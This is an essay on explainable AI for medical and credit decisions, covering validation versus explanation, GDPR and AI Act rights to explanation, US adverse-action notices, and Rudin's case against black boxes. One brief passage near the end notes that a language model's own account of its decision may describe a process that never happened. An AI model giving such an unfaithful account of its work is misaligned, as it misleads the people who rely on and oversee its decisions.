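In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply this standard to explanations themselves. A heat map may show that a model relied on one part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. They doubt that current methods can justify trust in a decision about one patient, and would rather see models validated thoroughly, including at other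 hospitals. Beam similarly advised looking at the list that Stanford's vaccine formula produces.

However, validation may show that something is wrong without showing what. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine. A test at a hospital with different machines could expose a drop in accuracy. A heat map with a bright spot over the word would suggest the cause, so even a method too weak to justify a diagnosis can help engineers repair a model.

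Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as preventing discrimination, and Krishnan argues that they can often pursue those goals in other ways. For example, a regulator can compare how often a lender wrongly refuses men and women without knowing anything about the lender's model.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that it is unfair to demand a more detailed account of a decision from a machine than from a person. Judges and doctors can't report what happened in their brains when they reached a decision, yet people accept the reasons they give.

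### What a test can leave out

Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that some systems need no explanation, such as software that places advertisements, sorts letters by postal code or prevents aircraft collisions. They don't need one because either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that people need explanations when a problem's formal statement is incomplete, which is different from being uncertain. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but they can't do this for something they never included in the problem. A model may choose treatments that lower cholesterol, for instance, without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Nobody can list every situation a self-driving car will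 meet, and a lender may not be able to define fairness completely or foresee every bias. Scientists may want knowledge, which has no formula. Even well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to judge case by case.

The pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk had this problem. Researchers scored them on predicting deaths under the usual treatment, while hospitals wanted to know who could safely go home. London could fairly reply that this was the wrong test, and that a trial should compare patients treated with and without the model's advice. But a trial can miss the problem too. Here are invented results, scaled to the same number of patients in each arm:

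| | Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 9,500 | 950 | 855 |
| With asthma | 500 | 25 | 75 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **975** | **930** |

The model prevents 45 deaths overall, so the trial is a success, yet three times as many asthma patients die. The researchers would notice only if they looked at asthma separately. They could check every group, but the 46 variables in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs. If they tested each pair with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would expect about 50 false alarms from a harmless model. They could see from a readable graph of the effect of asthma where to look before the trial started.

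This supports using explanations to guide tests, but it doesn't prove that the final model has to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one way among others to expose what a problem's definition leaves out. A second opinion is another way. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good. Rudin reports that several other models rated it as dangerously bad and that people found their cars covered in ash. People could see the mistake without an explanation, but outsiders couldn't find out what caused it, which makes it hard for them to judge when it might happen again.

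In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares using something that works without knowing why to borrowing money. Each debt may be sensible, but he worries about what happens as they add up. Drugs are one of his examples too. If doctors don't know how drugs work, they have to discover harmful combinations by testing, and the number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten drugs to 4,950 with 100. Models can also affect one another. If a bank's network uses a credit score from another company's network, and that company retrains its network, the bank's old test results may no longer apply, even though the bank has changed nothing.

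The bank can respond by testing again, and researchers can later find out how the model works, as they did with aspirin. Zittrain's argument is therefore a weak reason to reject one well-tested model. It better supports continuing to study models after they go into use and being careful about connecting many of them.

### A good average and a single case

A refused loan applicant wants to know about one decision, but accuracy is measured across a group. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 5,000 of them would default. A model that is right about 99% of those who would default and 99% of those who would repay would correctly refuse 4,950 applicants and wrongly refuse 950. About one refusal in six would be a mistake. The 99% figure wouldn't help any refused applicant find out whether they were among the 950.

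The comparison with medicines is weakest here. A patient can usually decline a drug, and may notice if it doesn't work. A loan applicant rarely chooses the lender's model, and the lender won't discover that it wrongly refused someone who would have repaid. Often only the applicant has both the knowledge and the motive to correct the mistake, but they need to be told what to correct, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else.

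Krishnan's approach suggests having a person reconsider the application from the beginning instead, which could correct some mistakes without any explanation of the model. But the applicant wouldn't know what evidence to bring, and a busy reviewer might just defer to the score. The reviewer needs to understand the score as well. Rudin notes that COMPAS, the formula used in American courts, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take this into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know that. In this case a plain list of what the score includes would be enough.

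Zerilli and colleagues are right that justifying a refusal shouldn't require a complete record of the network's calculation. But holding networks to the same standard as people still requires reasons wherever a person would have to give them. Judges give reasons so that a higher court can examine them, and the higher court doesn't need to know what happened in the judge's brain. If a loan officer refuses Ben because of two missed payments, Ben can ask why the bank lent to someone else with two, and the officer has to defend the difference or change the decision. A reason extracted from a network may be true for one applicant and false for the next, so Ben can't hold the bank to it in the same way unless the bank also explains when it applies.

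Explanations are useful for safety when they help people find a model's faults, though good enough tests can sometimes replace them. Fairness to the individual is a separate reason to explain a decision, and it applies even if the model is safe on average. This reason is stronger for someone refused a loan, who has a decision to dispute, than for a patient with a suspected stroke, who mostly needs the right diagnosis.

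### A ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions in some circumstances, such as when a contract requires it. The person affected can then ask for human involvement, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018, Rudin wrote that it was unclear whether explanations under this law had to be accurate or faithful to the model.

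The Court of Justice of the European Union gave part of the answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK, after the company Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated assessment of her credit. When CK asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her that its method had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

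The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain further. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK went to another court in Vienna. That court's expert thought she should receive the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check what it told her.

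The Vienna court asked the EU's judges what the GDPR requires. They answered that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and understandable form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, and the complexity of the calculation didn't excuse a failure to explain it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if CK's data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

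They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to such information when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK may not be able to verify what Dun & Bradstreet tells her, but somebody independent of the company can look at the evidence. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still has to decide CK's case.

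The word "actually" partly answers Rudin's question, because a neat description of a different calculation wouldn't meet the duty. But the judges didn't say how closely an explanation must match the real calculation, and no one yet knows how much simplification courts will accept.

The right is also limited to decisions made by software alone. A lender can't avoid it just by buying a score from another company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A bank whose staff seriously consider each case and sometimes depart from the score has a better argument that the right doesn't apply.

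### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill part of that gap, because it also covers decisions people make with AI's help. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, when a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can ask the organisation that used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

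Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but few people may be able to use it yet. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements for the listed uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so its original date still stands. But an applicant who invokes it today may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

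Another clause in the amendments could limit the right for much longer. For high-risk systems already in use before December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a private bank install a credit model in 2027, leave its design alone and avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change. Until courts interpret these clauses, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

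Even before the delay, AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argued that the new right might have limited practical effect because it partly overlapped with the GDPR. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a more demanding standard than naming the main elements of a decision. The GDPR could also change, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that lawmakers were still negotiating proposed amendments to it.

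### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific main reasons. A 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes the rule that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The requirement is meant to expose discrimination, let people correct mistakes and show them how to improve their credit.

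The required reasons can be quite specific. The law firm Venable (2023) cites an example from Regulation B in which a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too vague. But the CFPB notes in *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. American law thus requires accurate reasons but less explanation of the logic than the GDPR does.

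In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they couldn't use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), as one of 67 documents that also included the 2023 circular (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). This removed the agency's interpretation, but the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. NCLC (2025), an organisation of consumer lawyers, advises that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

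The CFPB may since have returned to its earlier position. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) that the agency issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, under which lenders that use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. The reported wording closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should confirm the new one with the CFPB before relying on it. Their duty under the Act is the same whether or not the new circular is confirmed.

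### Can post-hoc explanations meet these duties?

A post-hoc explanation can probably meet the American duty in many cases. In Ben's case, SHAP assigns equal blame to his missed payments and his recent applications for credit. A notice that listed both would describe factors the bank scored. But it wouldn't have to tell Ben that he needed to improve both, so he could still draw the wrong conclusion from a lawful notice.

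The danger is greater with a surrogate, a model that imitates the network, because the bank could give the applicant a reason based on a variable the network never used. The bank should at least check that the network uses the variable and that changing it would affect the applicant's score.

Even with a simple model, a lender has to use judgement to choose the "main" reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who passed or just passed, and these comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose the bank returns to its scorecard and refuses someone who lost 80 points for missed payments and gained 15 for time in their job.

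| Compared with | Average for missed payments | Average for time in job | Applicant's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −60 | +45 | 20 for payments, 30 for job |
| Applicants who just passed | −50 | +10 | 30 for payments, none for job |

The main reason is a short time in the job in the first comparison and missed payments in the second. SHAP also depends on a choice of starting point, so that dependence alone doesn't make SHAP unsuitable. The scorecard's advantage is that the bank can print the whole calculation next to the reason, and the applicant can see both shortfalls.

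The EU duty is harder to meet with SHAP values alone, since the person should be able to understand how the company used their data. A counterfactual is more promising. "You would have been approved with one fewer missed payment and one fewer application" is short, and the bank can confirm it by running the network again. But it shows Ben only one way to get a different result. Several counterfactuals would give him a better idea of how his data affected the decision, and the bank would probably also have to tell him which data it used.

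The EU duty requires an explanation to be concise and to describe what the company actually did, and these requirements can conflict. A few lines about a scorecard can do both, but a concise explanation of a large network will leave out most of the calculation, and a court will have to decide whether it left out too much. Passing on a language model's own account of its decision without testing it would be especially risky, because the account may describe a process that never happened.

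Regulators also can't judge a company's honesty from its explanations alone, since the owner of a biased model can make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking ones. They need access to the model so they can test it by changing the inputs themselves. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand the information they need for their work, but they also need staff with the time and skill to run these tests.

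### Requiring an interpretable model

None of these laws forbids black boxes. Rudin proposes that governments ban them for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box then could count as a kind of false advertising. She argues that companies otherwise have little reason to change, since they profit from selling secret models while other people suffer from the mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a long form, without consequences for the company that designed the form.

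The serious objections to this rule are practical. People who put accuracy first have little reason to object in principle, because the rule would apply only when no accuracy is lost. London defends using an opaque treatment that works, but doesn't give doctors a reason to prefer it to an equally good one that they understand.

One difficulty is that "equally well" needs a definition. Two models may be equally accurate overall but differ on the cases that matter most, and the measured gap in accuracy is uncertain. If two models disagree about 10% of cases, a test on 1,000 cases will typically misjudge the gap between them by about one percentage point. With 100,000 cases, the error falls to about 0.1 points. A small lender therefore often couldn't tell whether its black box was one point more accurate than an interpretable model, and the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof.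 Rudin would put that burden on the organisation that wants the black box.

But such an organisation can't prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. It can only show that it looked for one, and it may not have looked very hard. A network could also become illegal as soon as a researcher published a better scorecard. A workable rule would have to name the methods that organisations must try, say how small a gap counts as equal, and set dates for repeating the comparison. It would also have to define "interpretable", or a company could satisfy the rule with a formula of 5,000 terms.

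Companies also say that secrecy prevents people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed model should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. This is convincing for paying bills on time, but less so for fraud detection, where publishing the rules would help criminals evade detection. She acknowledges that companies might stop developing useful models if they couldn't keep them secret, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. She warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

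Rudin's weaker proposal would let organisations use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For tabular data this would take little work, since existing software can fit a good GAM quickly. Regulators and customers would also learn how large the difference in accuracy is, which they need to know to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of a clear explanation. An organisation could cheat by putting far more effort into the black box than into the interpretable model. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need access to the data, or an independent tester who had it.

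The reporting rule is the better place to start because it would supply the evidence needed to enforce a ban. The ban would then make most sense for lending and predicting reoffending, where the data are tabular, the people affected have decisions to contest, and interpretable models have often matched black boxes. It would have little effect on language models or many image models, which often have no equally capable interpretable alternative.

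Existing duties to explain refusals give lenders some reason to prefer interpretable models. A bank that uses a scorecard can show a refused applicant how their points add up, while a bank that uses a neural network has to produce an explanation, test it and perhaps defend it in court.
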